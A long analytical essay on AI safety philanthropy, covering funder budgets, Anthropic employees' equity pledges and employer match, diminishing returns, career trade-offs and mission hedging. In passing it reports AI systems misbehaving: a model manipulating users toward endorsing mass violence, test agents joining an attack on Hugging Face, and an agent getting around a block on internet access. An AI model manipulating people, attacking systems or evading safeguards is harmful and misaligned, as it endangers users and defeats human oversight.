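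A gift can also pay for a single project. Founders Pledge lists $200,000 for a six-month task force at Apart Research to test whether AI models manipulate people, and $500,000 for a team at the research group FAR.AI that does similar work for EU regulators. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own test and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, which is an easier result to check than most safety research produces.

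### How much money the field has

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Manifund uses a wider definition and covers more funders.

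| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | 12 |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
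| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | $138 million | 11 |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion | About 140 |

The totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and they leave out the labs' own research and most government spending. Many of the entries are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its safety-related grants by 1 November.

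AI safety work has grown less than its funding. Coefficient Giving committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its largest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation that has yet to hire most of the people the money could pay for. Much of what funders committed in 2026 will therefore pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

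### How lab staff may divide their gifts

Anthropic's staff have not published a breakdown of their pledges by cause. Transformer reported that by March 2026 staff had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including supporters of AI regulation. This is tiny compared with the equity they have pledged.

Charities in other fields expect a large share of lab employees' donations. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects other donors to give more later. Four animal welfare funds say they could use about $120 million in new money in a year, and *The $120 Million Question* asks Anthropic donors directly for it. One article in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively on global development.

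Coefficient Giving grew out of the same movement as many Anthropic donors, so its budget is a rough guide to the share of their giving that might go to AI safety. In 2025 about a third of its money went to AI safety. Lab staff might give a larger share because they know the field, or a smaller one because some safety groups refuse their money. Astralis, for example, takes no gifts from employees of major AI companies.

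If a third of the $65.7 billion in staff pledges and match goes to AI safety, the yearly amount depends on how quickly donors spend it. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one participant says wealthy Americans have historically given about 1–1.5% of their wealth a year. Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* assumes about 10%. Donor-advised funds pay out about a quarter of their assets a year, according to Fortune (2026).

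At 1.5% a year, AI safety would get about $330 million from Anthropic staff. It would get $2.2 billion at 10%, which is more than the whole field expects to receive in 2026, and $5.3 billion at 24%. The lowest rate describes people who have made no promise to give, so it is probably too low for staff who would lose a match by keeping their shares. But most staff can't give much before spring 2027, and the highest rate applies only to money already in a fund.

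### Crowding

If doubling a field's funding halves the value of the next opportunity, as Anschell guessed, and F is the field's total yearly funding, then

value of next dollar = k / F,

where k is a constant. Adding up the value of every dollar as funding rises from F₁ to F₂ gives

added value = k × ln(F₂ / F₁).

The total grows with the logarithm of F, so each doubling of F does the same amount of good but costs twice as much as the one before. Going from $0.5 billion to $1 billion would help as much as going from $4 billion to $8 billion.

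The next table applies this rule to the three payout rates, using $570 million as the 2025 total. For simplicity, it keeps other funders' giving at its 2026 level.

| Yearly funding for AI safety | Total | Value of the next dollar (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.57 billion | 1.00 |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | 0.31 |
| 2026 level plus Anthropic staff at 1.5% | $2.2 billion | 0.26 |
| 2026 level plus Anthropic staff at 10% | $4.0 billion | 0.14 |
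| 2026 level plus Anthropic staff at 24% | $7.1 billion | 0.08 |

If each doubling of the field's funding halves the good an extra dollar does, one doubling would cancel a 1:1 match and two would cancel a 3:1 match. Funding has already more than tripled since 2025. By this rule, a dollar matched at 3:1 in 2026 does slightly more good than an unmatched dollar did in 2025, and a dollar matched at 1:1 does about 40% less.

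Anschell offered this as a plausible guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If doubling the money cut the value of the next dollar by only 30%, a dollar in 2026 would be worth 55% of one in 2025, instead of 31%.

### Giving before the Anthropic donors

According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman argued in December 2025 that donations would be worth more before a wave of money from Anthropic arrived than afterwards. He imagined a charity that would get $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next. A donor with $200,000 could give all of it in the first year or half in each year. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if given in the first year but by only 1% if given in the second. By the logarithmic formula, it would do almost nine times as much good in the first year.

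Kaufman also favoured giving early because running a biosecurity project had taught him that organisations take time to grow, so money that helps them hire now also helps them use larger gifts later. He recognised that those larger gifts might not come, since Anthropic could fail or its staff might want to fund other things. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, groups that had relied on its foundation's promises lost their grants.

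Events since then have mostly supported Kaufman, though the first wave of new money came from sources other than Anthropic staff. Funding for AI safety more than tripled in 2026, while most Anthropic staff still couldn't sell their shares. Coefficient Giving increased its spending partly because it also expected new donors and wanted organisations to be ready for them. When large funders act on Kaufman's argument, they reduce the advantage of giving early. Someone with cash in December 2026 can still give before most of the Anthropic money arrives, but the field is much better funded than it was when Kaufman gave.

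### Whether the field can use more

The 1/F rule assumes that the best projects get money first, which was not quite true in 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team raised its grants from $40 million to more than $140 million over that period, and Julian Hazell, who works there, wrote that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the rule had held for the team's own grants, the value of the next dollar would have fallen by about 70%. The team had been too small to find and check many good proposals, so strong ones remained when it grew. Hazell's claim is a funder's judgement of its own grants, but it is a good reason not to treat the formula as a forecast.

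Small projects also had trouble getting money in 2026. Grantmaking.ai, a new funding platform, set out to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a range that *We're building Grantmaking.ai* says big funders can't serve. It funded 33 of 581 applications, for a total of $1 million, according to Manifund. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 of those got nothing from the round. Funding those 58 at the average grant size would have cost less than $2 million.

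Much larger sums could go to compute. Raising one researcher's compute budget from $60,000 to $225,000 uses another $165,000 without the organisation hiring anyone. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for more compute and to pay higher salaries. Higher salaries are a less certain gain, because they may attract better people or may just raise the price of the same work.

Policy groups could also use more money. In a discussion of *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems*, one commenter doubted that AI safety could use much new money effectively except in politics. But the employer match covers only 501(c)(3) charities, so most of the new money would be hard to use in politics.

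New organisations have the most room to grow, but they take the longest to build. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on how far along they are. If enough of them succeed, the field could use several billion dollars a year in 2029 without the steep fall shown in the table. If few do, much of the money will go to organisations that already have plenty of funding.

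### What is in shortest supply

Funders mostly say they need people more than money. Coefficient Giving says its staff's time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that there are too few organisations to turn money into work, and that good founders are hard to find. The fund will mostly make grants below $150,000, partly to make starting an organisation less risky.

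Grantmakers are few. About 140 staff are expected to give out $1.85 billion in 2026, or about $13 million each. At that rate, another $2.2 billion a year from Anthropic donors would require about 165 more people, and grantmakers with good judgement take years to train. Yet Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, a month after the organization said it was hiring aggressively. It may have been recruiting through personal contacts, but funders who complain of being short-staffed don't always have vacancies.

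AI safety is short of people who can lead research or run a team, but not of beginners, since MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and BlueDot has grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Organisations growing this fast need managers for their new staff, and experienced researchers often have to manage instead of doing their own work. There is less direct evidence about managers than about grantmakers, but large grants will probably make the shortage worse.

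Some parts of the field are still short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many safety projects their first grant, gave out $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Longview is also closing a fund that was open to small donors, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. So a researcher who needed $40,000 to test an idea could have found it harder to get even as the field's total funding tripled.

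### The lab employee as grantmaker

An employee who works on AI models every day can often judge a technical proposal better than a professional grantmaker. In August 2023, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and three others approved $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received the $160 million grant, according to *Regranting in 2026*.

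Hubinger made his part of the grant as a "regrantor", choosing where other donors' money went, so he contributed judgement rather than equity. Manifund picked this example to raise money, and most early grants lead to much less. Its 22 regrantors have made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

An employee can also fund work that large funders avoid. In 2025 Coefficient Giving said that it provided a large share of the field's funding and asked other donors to help correct its blind spots. It has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's last dollar, because they include work that the funder is badly placed to support. If that is still true, choosing a neglected project could matter as much as the employer match. An employee who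 gives to the large groups that Coefficient Giving already funds does not get this advantage.

Employees who donate used to have the advantage of speed as well, but some grantmakers are now fast too. BlueDot decides on small grants in five days on average, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematician's new safety institute twelve days after first speaking to him. An employee can be faster only if she already has cash in her donor-advised fund, and even then she can't use the fund to pay an independent researcher directly.

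The main problem for a lab employee who donates is time. *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems* draws on conversations with Anthropic staff and reports that most don't want to be grantmakers and would rather find a fund manager they trust. Some find direct pitches from charities stressful, especially on top of a 60- to 80-hour week. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* also recommends pooled funds with specialist grantmakers, because the field changes quickly and impact is hard to measure. A solo donor tends to hear about well-known organisations, which often need her money least.

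Funds also have a weakness, because their grantmakers often think alike. One critic in the same discussion argued that the AI funds coordinate heavily, so sending all donations through them would mean fewer experiments and put a few dozen people in charge of most of the money. Having more employees choose grantees themselves would help only if they disagree with the funds for good reasons. Friends who work at one lab and share its view of AI risk could easily all make the same mistakes.

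The employee with $1.36 million could not sensibly give it all away in small grants. At grantmaking.ai's average of about $30,000, she would need to make 45 grants, and at its acceptance rate she would have to review nearly 800 applications. She could give most of the money to a fund or an established group and use $150,000 to fund five small projects in the part of the field she knows best.

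## Weighing donations against the employee's own work

To judge whether a lab is the right place for her, an employee has to add up her direct work and her donations and compare the total with what she could do elsewhere. A convenient unit is the researcher-year, one year's work by a typical researcher at a safety nonprofit, which costs about $300,000.

### The comparison

In its simplest form, a year in the lab job is worth

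R + vD(1 + m) − H

and a year in the alternative job is worth

R′ + vD′.

The terms are:

- **R** is the value of her direct work at the lab, in researcher-years. If R is 1, she does as much good as a typical nonprofit researcher.
- **D** is what she gives in a year, and **m** is the employer match (1 for a 1:1 match, 3 for a 3:1 match).
- **v** is the value of each dollar given to AI safety. At $300,000 per researcher it is 1/300,000, but it falls as more donors fund the same field.
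- **H** is the harm the job does by helping the company advance AI, measured as the number of researcher-years it would take to make up for it.
- **R′** and **D′** are her direct work and her gifts in the other job.

### Three employees

Suppose three Anthropic employees each pledge 25% of their equity to AI safety. For simplicity, assume the shares cost them nothing and ignore tax.

The first, a safety researcher, joined in early 2023, when investors were paying $1.12 a share, and received shares worth $200,000. At the IPO price they are worth $14.8 million, or $3.7 million for each of the four years she had to work for them. The second joined in 2025 and vests $500,000 a year. The third joins in December 2026 with $200,000 of RSUs, and the share price stays constant from then on.

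| Joined | Equity vesting per year | Own gift | Gift with match | Researcher-years funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, 3:1 match | $3.7 million | $925,000 | $3.7 million | 12.3 |
| 2025, 1:1 match | $500,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 | 0.83 |
| December 2026, 1:1 match | $50,000 | $12,500 | $25,000 | 0.08 |

The first employee pays for a dozen researchers, and the third, a new hire, pays for one researcher for a month. If the new hire had $1.1 million of RSUs instead of $200,000, she could fund almost half of one researcher's time.

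The 2023 figure is a poor argument for joining a lab today, because it depends on a price rise that nobody could count on. At the share price when she joined, $50,000 of her shares would vest each year, and the same pledge and match would bring charities $50,000, enough to fund a sixth of a researcher.

It is also a poor argument for staying, because by December 2026 nearly all of her original grant has vested and she can give those shares away wherever she works. She should check, though, whether the match still applies after she leaves. In deciding whether to resign, she should count only the equity she would earn from now on. The 2025 hire has more at stake, since she would give up $500,000 of equity for each year she leaves early.

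### The person the lab would have hired instead

The lab's next choice would also have done some work, made some gifts and caused some harm. Marking that person's terms with a zero, the lab job adds

(R − R₀) + v[D(1 + m) − D₀(1 + m₀)] − (H − H₀).

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* provides some evidence of how much more an employer's first choice adds than the runner-up. It covered 25 people at a meeting for leaders of effective altruism's community-building organisations. Respondents estimated how much money they would need to accept their second choice for a job instead of their first, and how much to leave the job empty. The averages were $455,278 and $1.45 million for a senior post, and $88,737 and $272,222 for a junior one. In both cases, the first choice's advantage over the second was about a third of the value of filling the post, which implies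 that the runner-up would do about two-thirds as much good.

The figure may differ at a lab. Anthropic probably has more strong applicants than a small nonprofit does, so its runner-up is probably closer to its first choice.

The pledges of Anthropic's staff give a rough idea of how much an employee's replacement would donate. Staff have pledged about 9% of their equity, and if a third of that goes to AI safety, an average replacement would give the field 3% of her equity. The employees in the table give 25%, so about an eighth of their gifts would have reached AI safety anyway, and the rest is extra. At a lab where few people worry about AI risk, almost the whole gift would be extra.

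The outside job needs the same treatment. A nonprofit that loses her can hire its own second choice, and if she would have worked independently on a grant, the funder can give the money to someone else. This matters because investors and customers pay for her at the lab, while donors pay for her outside it. If she costs donors K dollars a year, the alternative adds

R′ − vK + vD′.

These formulas leave out what the lab's second-choice candidate does instead. If that person takes another safety job, the field still has their work, and the employee has displaced less than the formulas imply. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight.

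How much an employee's own work matters depends on seniority. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of what organisations had published about hiring, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If a beginner turns down a job, someone else can therefore take it. The review found far fewer people who can supervise those beginners or run an organisation's operations, so a senior person is much harder to replace, inside or outside the labs.

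### The break-even

The employee should be indifferent between the two jobs when they add the same amount. Setting the two net formulas equal gives the value her outside work would need to have:

R′ = (R − R₀) + v[D(1 + m) − D₀(1 + m₀)] − (H − H₀) + v(K − D′).

This comparison assumes that each employee's lab work is worth one researcher-year, that the runner-up for her job would do two-thirds of it, and that the job does no net harm. It also assumes that outside the lab she would cost donors $300,000 a year and give $10,000 from her salary. The break-even is then about 12 researcher-years for the 2023 hire, 2.0 for the 2025 hire and 1.4 for the new hire.

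The 2025 hire would therefore have to do twice as much good outside the lab as inside it for leaving to be the better choice. The new hire's gift contributes only 0.07 of her break-even of 1.4. Most of her break-even comes from the $300,000 that donors would have to provide for her.

A very productive researcher would probably be productive both at the lab and outside it. If the 2025 hire is equally good in both places, staying and leaving are equally valuable when she is as productive as about 2.5 typical researchers. Above that she should leave, because the lab's runner-up would do two-thirds of her work, whereas the outside grant would otherwise have gone to a typical researcher.

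The next table changes one assumption at a time for the 2025 hire, with her lab work fixed at one researcher-year unless the table gives another value.

| Change | Break-even value of outside work |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Her lab work is worth 2 instead of 1 | 2.4 |
| The runner-up is just as good | 1.7 |
| The lab would have left the job empty | 2.8 |
| No match | 1.7 |
| A 3:1 match | 2.8 |
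| An extra dollar does half as much good | 1.2 |
| The job does a net harm of one researcher-year | 1.0 |

Crowding has a large effect because it affects the value of both jobs. When money is plentiful, her gift buys less, and donors give up less by paying her to work outside the lab. Halving the value of a dollar may understate the effect, given how much the field's funding grew in 2026.

The match matters much less to the 2025 hire than to the 2023 hire, whose break-even would still be about 6 if an extra dollar did half as much good. Unlike the other inputs, harm has no obvious upper limit. If the 2025 hire's net harm were two researcher-years a year, almost any useful outside job would be better for her than staying.

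### What organisations say a hire is worth

An employee can avoid some of this arithmetic by asking the organisations she admires, as 80,000 Hours suggests, whether they would rather have her on staff or receive $30,000 a year from her in donations.

On the averages that Rethink Priorities collected, a $250,000 gift is worth nearly three times as much to an organisation as hiring its first choice for a junior job instead of its second. For a senior job, the average is $455,278, so the gift is worth a little over half as much as getting the first choice. But the organisations were valuing a hire rather than a year of work. If a senior person stays for three years, $455,278 comes to about $152,000 a year, and the 2025 hire's gifts would be worth more than that.

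These prices are very uncertain. Respondents had 30 minutes to complete the survey, some found the questions too difficult, and answers to the same question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A few large answers pull up the averages. The wording also left it unclear whether an organisation with an empty post would keep the salary it saved. An organisation that already has more cash than it can use will put a high price on a good hire, even if the hire would add little.

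The respondents did not run AI safety labs, and they answered before AI safety funding more than tripled. With more money available, safety organisations today would probably want a larger donation in place of a good senior researcher.

Earlier surveys produced higher figures, partly because they asked about a bigger loss. They asked about losing an existing employee who then couldn't work for anyone else for three years, and made no allowance for a replacement. *Quant model for AI safety donations* cites a 2018 survey in which effective altruist organisations valued junior hires at $450,000 and senior hires at $3 million over three years. Other rounds gave figures above $1 million and $7 million respectively.

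*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, from 2024, used 50 responses from blog readers with experience in AI alignment. It is closer to the subject but even less precise. The median respondent thought $125,000 given to a good grantmaker was worth as much as one extra technical researcher. By that estimate, the 2025 hire's $250,000 would be worth two researchers, instead of the 0.83 researcher-years in the first table.

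One reader asked whether some of the survey's units meant one year of work or a whole career, which could change the answer many times over. Another said that $100,000, the rounded median, was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort. If so, training programmes were a bargain by the respondents' own standards, though a third reader objected that the last person admitted may be weaker than the average graduate.

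In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running safety organisations described whom they expected to hire and which qualities were hardest to find. An employee would do better to ask two or three of them what a hire is currently worth in donations than to rely on averages from 2024.

### Safety, general and capabilities jobs

Everything so far assumes a job that does no net harm. Whether that is realistic depends mostly on what the employee does all day.

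Safety jobs include research on alignment, testing for dangerous abilities, writing the company's safety policies and protecting its models from theft. But these jobs can also speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This technique made models easier to control, and therefore more useful and more attractive to build on. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research lowers risk on balance, but notes that people disagree sharply about which research does.

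General jobs, such as sales, recruitment, communications and fundraising, mainly make the company more successful, so they are good if the company's success is good for the world. 80,000 Hours advises against them unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it.

People who trust Anthropic can point to its 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set safety conditions for building stronger models and seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. Critics reply that Anthropic gave early investors the impression it would not advance the frontier, then advanced it in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus. For a salesperson, H could be negative if Anthropic's supporters are right, and is positive if its critics are right.

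Capabilities jobs make models more powerful. 80,000 Hours thinks building ever larger models speeds up progress the most, while fine-tuning and product work contribute less. It also mentions the counterargument that if researchers slow down now while computing power keeps growing, progress could be faster and more dangerous later.

H can be roughly estimated for a capabilities engineer. An anonymous adviser quoted in the 80,000 Hours guide noted that about 6,000 authors attended the AI conference NeurIPS in 2021, so one more person adds only 1/6,000 to the field. The adviser took this as a sign that the harm is small. But if the engineer speeds up progress by that proportion, each year of his work brings dangerous systems about an hour and a half closer, and everyone in AI safety loses that time. AI safety spends $1.85 billion a year, and 1/6,000 of that is about $308,000, roughly the cost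 of one researcher-year.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. AI research has grown since 2021, and progress also depends on chips and data, so one person may matter less. But an engineer at a frontier lab probably has far more influence than the average conference author. The estimate also counts only lost research time and leaves out the chance that he helps build the system that causes the catastrophe.

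80,000 Hours recommends judging other careers against earning to give in a harmless job, which for the engineer could be an ordinary technology job. If he has the same equity as the 2025 hire and would give $125,000 a year of his own money in either job, as Jeff Kaufman could at Google, the lab's advantage is the match. After subtracting what the next candidate would have given, the match is worth about a third of a researcher-year. On the estimate above, the harm from the lab job is three times as large. Even a 3:1 match would only make the benefit and the harm about equal.

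Someone who narrowly misses a capabilities job at Anthropic will probably take one at another AI company, so most of the runner-up's work happens even if the engineer takes the job. If so, he can't discount his harm by the full two-thirds on the grounds that the runner-up would have done that much in his place. That discount would leave a net harm of about a third of a researcher-year, equal to the advantage of the match. Crowding also weakens his case, because his gifts pay for additional researchers, who do less good when the field already has plenty of money. Lost time, by contrast, deprives the field of typical researchers' work.

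### Whether gifts can make up for a harmful job

Some people think the engineer should not do this calculation at all. 80,000 Hours advises against taking harmful jobs even to make large donations, and says that people who think they are the exception are almost certainly wrong. Its example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it once featured on the same page. He founded FTX with the stated aim of earning to give, and billions of dollars of customers' money went missing when the exchange collapsed.

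A capabilities engineer at a lab has a similar reason to misjudge his own case, because a low estimate of H lets him keep a very well-paid job. This is true even though he is not committing fraud and may sincerely believe that his company makes the world safer. The moral objection also doesn't depend on the size of H. 80,000 Hours argues that there is a strong common-sense case against doing work one believes is harmful, even if someone else would do it anyway.

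Others extend the objection to every job at a frontier lab, including safety research. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no lab has a workable plan for aligning systems smarter than people, and that one more researcher would not improve the odds by much. A researcher who did find something important might be bound by an agreement not to take it outside the company. Another critic said in an online discussion that it would be worth paying people interested in advanced AI to stay out of the industry.

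The secrecy argument is a good reason to lower R for research that a lab keeps to itself. The claim that one more researcher barely changes the odds is less useful for choosing a job, because it applies to a nonprofit researcher too. The choice depends on whether the employee can do more inside or outside the lab, and the lab's models and computing power are an advantage for some kinds of research.

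Many safety staff at labs would say that their donations are irrelevant to whether they should work there. Carlsmith took his job at Anthropic for the work itself. He was unsure whether Anthropic was the best place to do it, and joined partly to find out. According to a summary of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also promised to leave if his impact, his freedom to speak or his view of the risks warranted it. For someone like him, R alone has to justify the job, and any donations are extra.

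Holden Karnofsky told Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours' podcast, that there is probably now a way to use almost any skill to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he may not be impartial. If he is right, the range of useful direct work has grown, which raises R for people who would once have had little to offer except money, and raises R′ as well.

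The published advice mostly supports this order of priorities. In its guide to lab jobs (last substantially updated in August 2024), 80,000 Hours considers some safety roles at labs among the most valuable jobs available to people who are good at them, and mentions donating the pay only in passing. It also says that earning to give is not usually the best path and is most worth considering for causes that lack money more than people. Most funders say AI safety is now short of people.

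### Leaving with the shares

For staff who already have valuable equity, some of the best alternatives are jobs that didn't exist a few years ago. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab employees that their unusual expertise and influence may not last. It mentions two former OpenAI employees: Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

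Grantmaking shows how large R′ can be. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says a new AI grantmaker there would probably give out more than $30 million in the first year. With one fewer grantmaker, he says, that money would usually go out a year later. If spending it a year sooner makes it 5% more valuable, moving $30 million is worth $1.5 million. That equals five researcher-years and is six times the value of the 2025 hire's gift and match.

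Muehlhauser was describing jobs on his own team, and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder. The shortage seems real, since *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals to free its staff for other work. But these jobs are hard to get, and the calculation assumes she would choose grants as well as the people already there. If crowding halves the value of a dollar, it also halves the five researcher-years.

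Suppose the 2025 hire resigns for work like this after two years, when she has $1 million of vested equity and has donated nothing. She can still give the $250,000 she planned to donate from those two years, which becomes $500,000 if the match still applies. Charities lose only the gifts she would have made from later vesting, worth $250,000 a year with the match.

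## How the link between share price and AI progress changes the value of a gift

Each calculation in the comparison of jobs assumed a single share price and a single value for a donated dollar. Both will change before most Anthropic staff can give much, and they may change together. If AI advances quickly, the shares may rise just as safety work becomes more urgent, so donors would have the most money when it does the most good. But the same rise would make thousands of other donors richer, and each extra dollar might then do less for the field.

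### Price times value

Let P be the price at which a charity sells a donated share, and V the good that one dollar does at that time. The share then does P × V of good. The donor knows neither number in advance, so she has to average over the possible outcomes, which gives the expected value, written E.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high at the same time:

Cov(P,V) = E[(P − E[P])(V − E[V])].

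Multiplying out the brackets gives E[PV] − E[P]E[V], and therefore

E[PV] = E[P]E[V] + Cov(P,V).

The first term is the good the share would do on average if its price were unrelated to the usefulness of money. The covariance adds to this if the two tend to rise together and subtracts from it if one tends to rise as the other falls.

Suppose a share will be worth $160 in an AI boom or $20 in a slump, with equal odds, for an average of $90. If a dollar does 2 units of good in the boom and 1 in the slump, the share does 320 units in the boom and 20 in the slump, an average of 170. If instead a dollar does 0.5 units in the boom because of crowding and 2 in the slump because money is scarce, the share does 80 units in the boom and 40 in the slump, an average of 60.

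| | Good per dollar, boom | Good per dollar, slump | Expected good if unrelated | Covariance | Expected good per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money does more in the boom | 2 | 1 | 135 | +35 | 170 |
| Money does less in the boom | 0.5 | 2 | 112.5 | −52.5 | 60 |

Suppose the donor can sell the share today for $90 and keep the cash until she knows which outcome has occurred. In the first case, the cash would do 135 units of good on average, so she should keep the share unless someone offers more than about $113. In the second case, the cash would do 112.5 units, almost twice as much as the share, so she should accept anything above $48. Two donors who agree about the share price can therefore differ by more than a factor of two on what the share is worth to charity.

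### Why lab shares might follow AI progress, and why they might not

A lab earns money by selling access to its models. Better models can do more work, so customers buy more access and investors pay more for the shares. Nairametrics' *Anthropic stock falls below $83 IPO price days after record debut* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's AI progress and share price have clearly risen together over several years.

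Anthropic's shares could fall even while AI is progressing very fast. A rival might make the advance, or developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might offer something nearly as good for much less. A government might also stop a lab from selling a powerful model because the technology had become dangerous. The lab's shares would then fall when a safety donor would most want to have money.

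Shares also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today and raise the cost of building data centres.

### What AI shares did in autumn 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 are a poor test of these ideas because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and had no daily share price. In July, OpenAI's test agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks.

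There is better evidence from September. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow the development of more powerful AI, and leaders of other AI companies backed him. On Monday the chip maker Nvidia closed down 3.3% and its rival AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Intel fell 6% and SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

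These falls are what one would expect if AI shares depend on fast progress, but Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet all rose that day. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were starting to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. The falls also had other causes. Sam Altman had just ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, which may explain much of SoftBank's fall, and Mint's *US market crash* mentions that markets expected interest rates to rise that week.

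A lab might even gain from a pause, at least for a while, because it could spend less on training and keep selling its existing models. Joel Brookhart, who covers AI companies at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that "there's not going to be a material slowdown" in growth.

AI shares also recovered from the September losses within a week, helped by excitement about Meta's AI assistant, according to *KI-Euphorie bekommt Dämpfer* (Stephan and Kurschat, 2026). They fell again on 28 September, after OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because an agent had got around a block on internet access. Meta lost about 3% and Intel about 4% before the New York market opened. In Seoul the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 4%, but finanzen.at's *Tech-Aktien unter Druck* (2026) also attributes the fall to bad news from the Middle East and wider doubts about the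 pace of data-centre building.

Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks. They fell 8.5% on 20 November, the day after the listing, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*. South Korea's main share index had already dropped 4.7% that morning, according to Gulf News. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) lists worries about slow returns on AI spending, political opposition to data centres and a leadership crisis at Nvidia. Fund manager Robert Pavlik told the newspaper that investors doubted the market more than they doubted Anthropic.

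That explanation fits the next trading day less well. Nairametrics reported that Nvidia's shares jumped nearly 30% after it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, and that other AI stocks rallied but Anthropic's did not. On 24 November, Anthropic's shares fell as much as 13%, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* suggests that Huang's return might have been bad for Anthropic because he strongly supports open-weight models.

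On 4 December the two companies' share prices again moved in opposite directions. Nvidia fell nearly 8% after reports that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets and that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Anthropic closed at a record $126, possibly because some investors took OpenAI's trouble as a sign that Anthropic was succeeding.

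Anthropic's shares rose 71% in the nine days between 25 November and that record, but AI did not become 71% more capable in that time. The price is therefore a very noisy measure of AI progress over a few weeks, and a donor who can sell only at certain times may sell on a day when the price is low, even during a boom. The link is probably much stronger over five years, but much of a donor's gain or loss will probably still depend on whether Anthropic beats its rivals.

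### Mission hedging

Economists had studied the covariance problem before anyone held valuable Anthropic shares. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), Brigitte Roth Tran, an economist at the Federal Reserve, asked how much a foundation should invest in a company whose activities it opposes. Many foundations sell such shares on principle, while others ignore the question and invest for the highest return. Roth Tran suggested that some foundations should buy more of these shares than an ordinary investor would, a strategy she called mission hedging.

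Her example is a foundation that fights lung cancer. If smoking increases, tobacco companies make more money and the foundation has more work to do. If the foundation owned tobacco shares, its budget would grow as smoking increased and shrink only when smoking declined and it needed less money.

In her model, the foundation invests an endowment a₀. An unexpected event then changes both its returns and the level of the harmful activity, and it spends whatever it has on reducing the harm. When it moves a little money from investment k to investment j, its expected utility changes at the rate

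a₀ Cov(U, rⱼ − rₖ) + a₀ E[U] E[rⱼ − rₖ].

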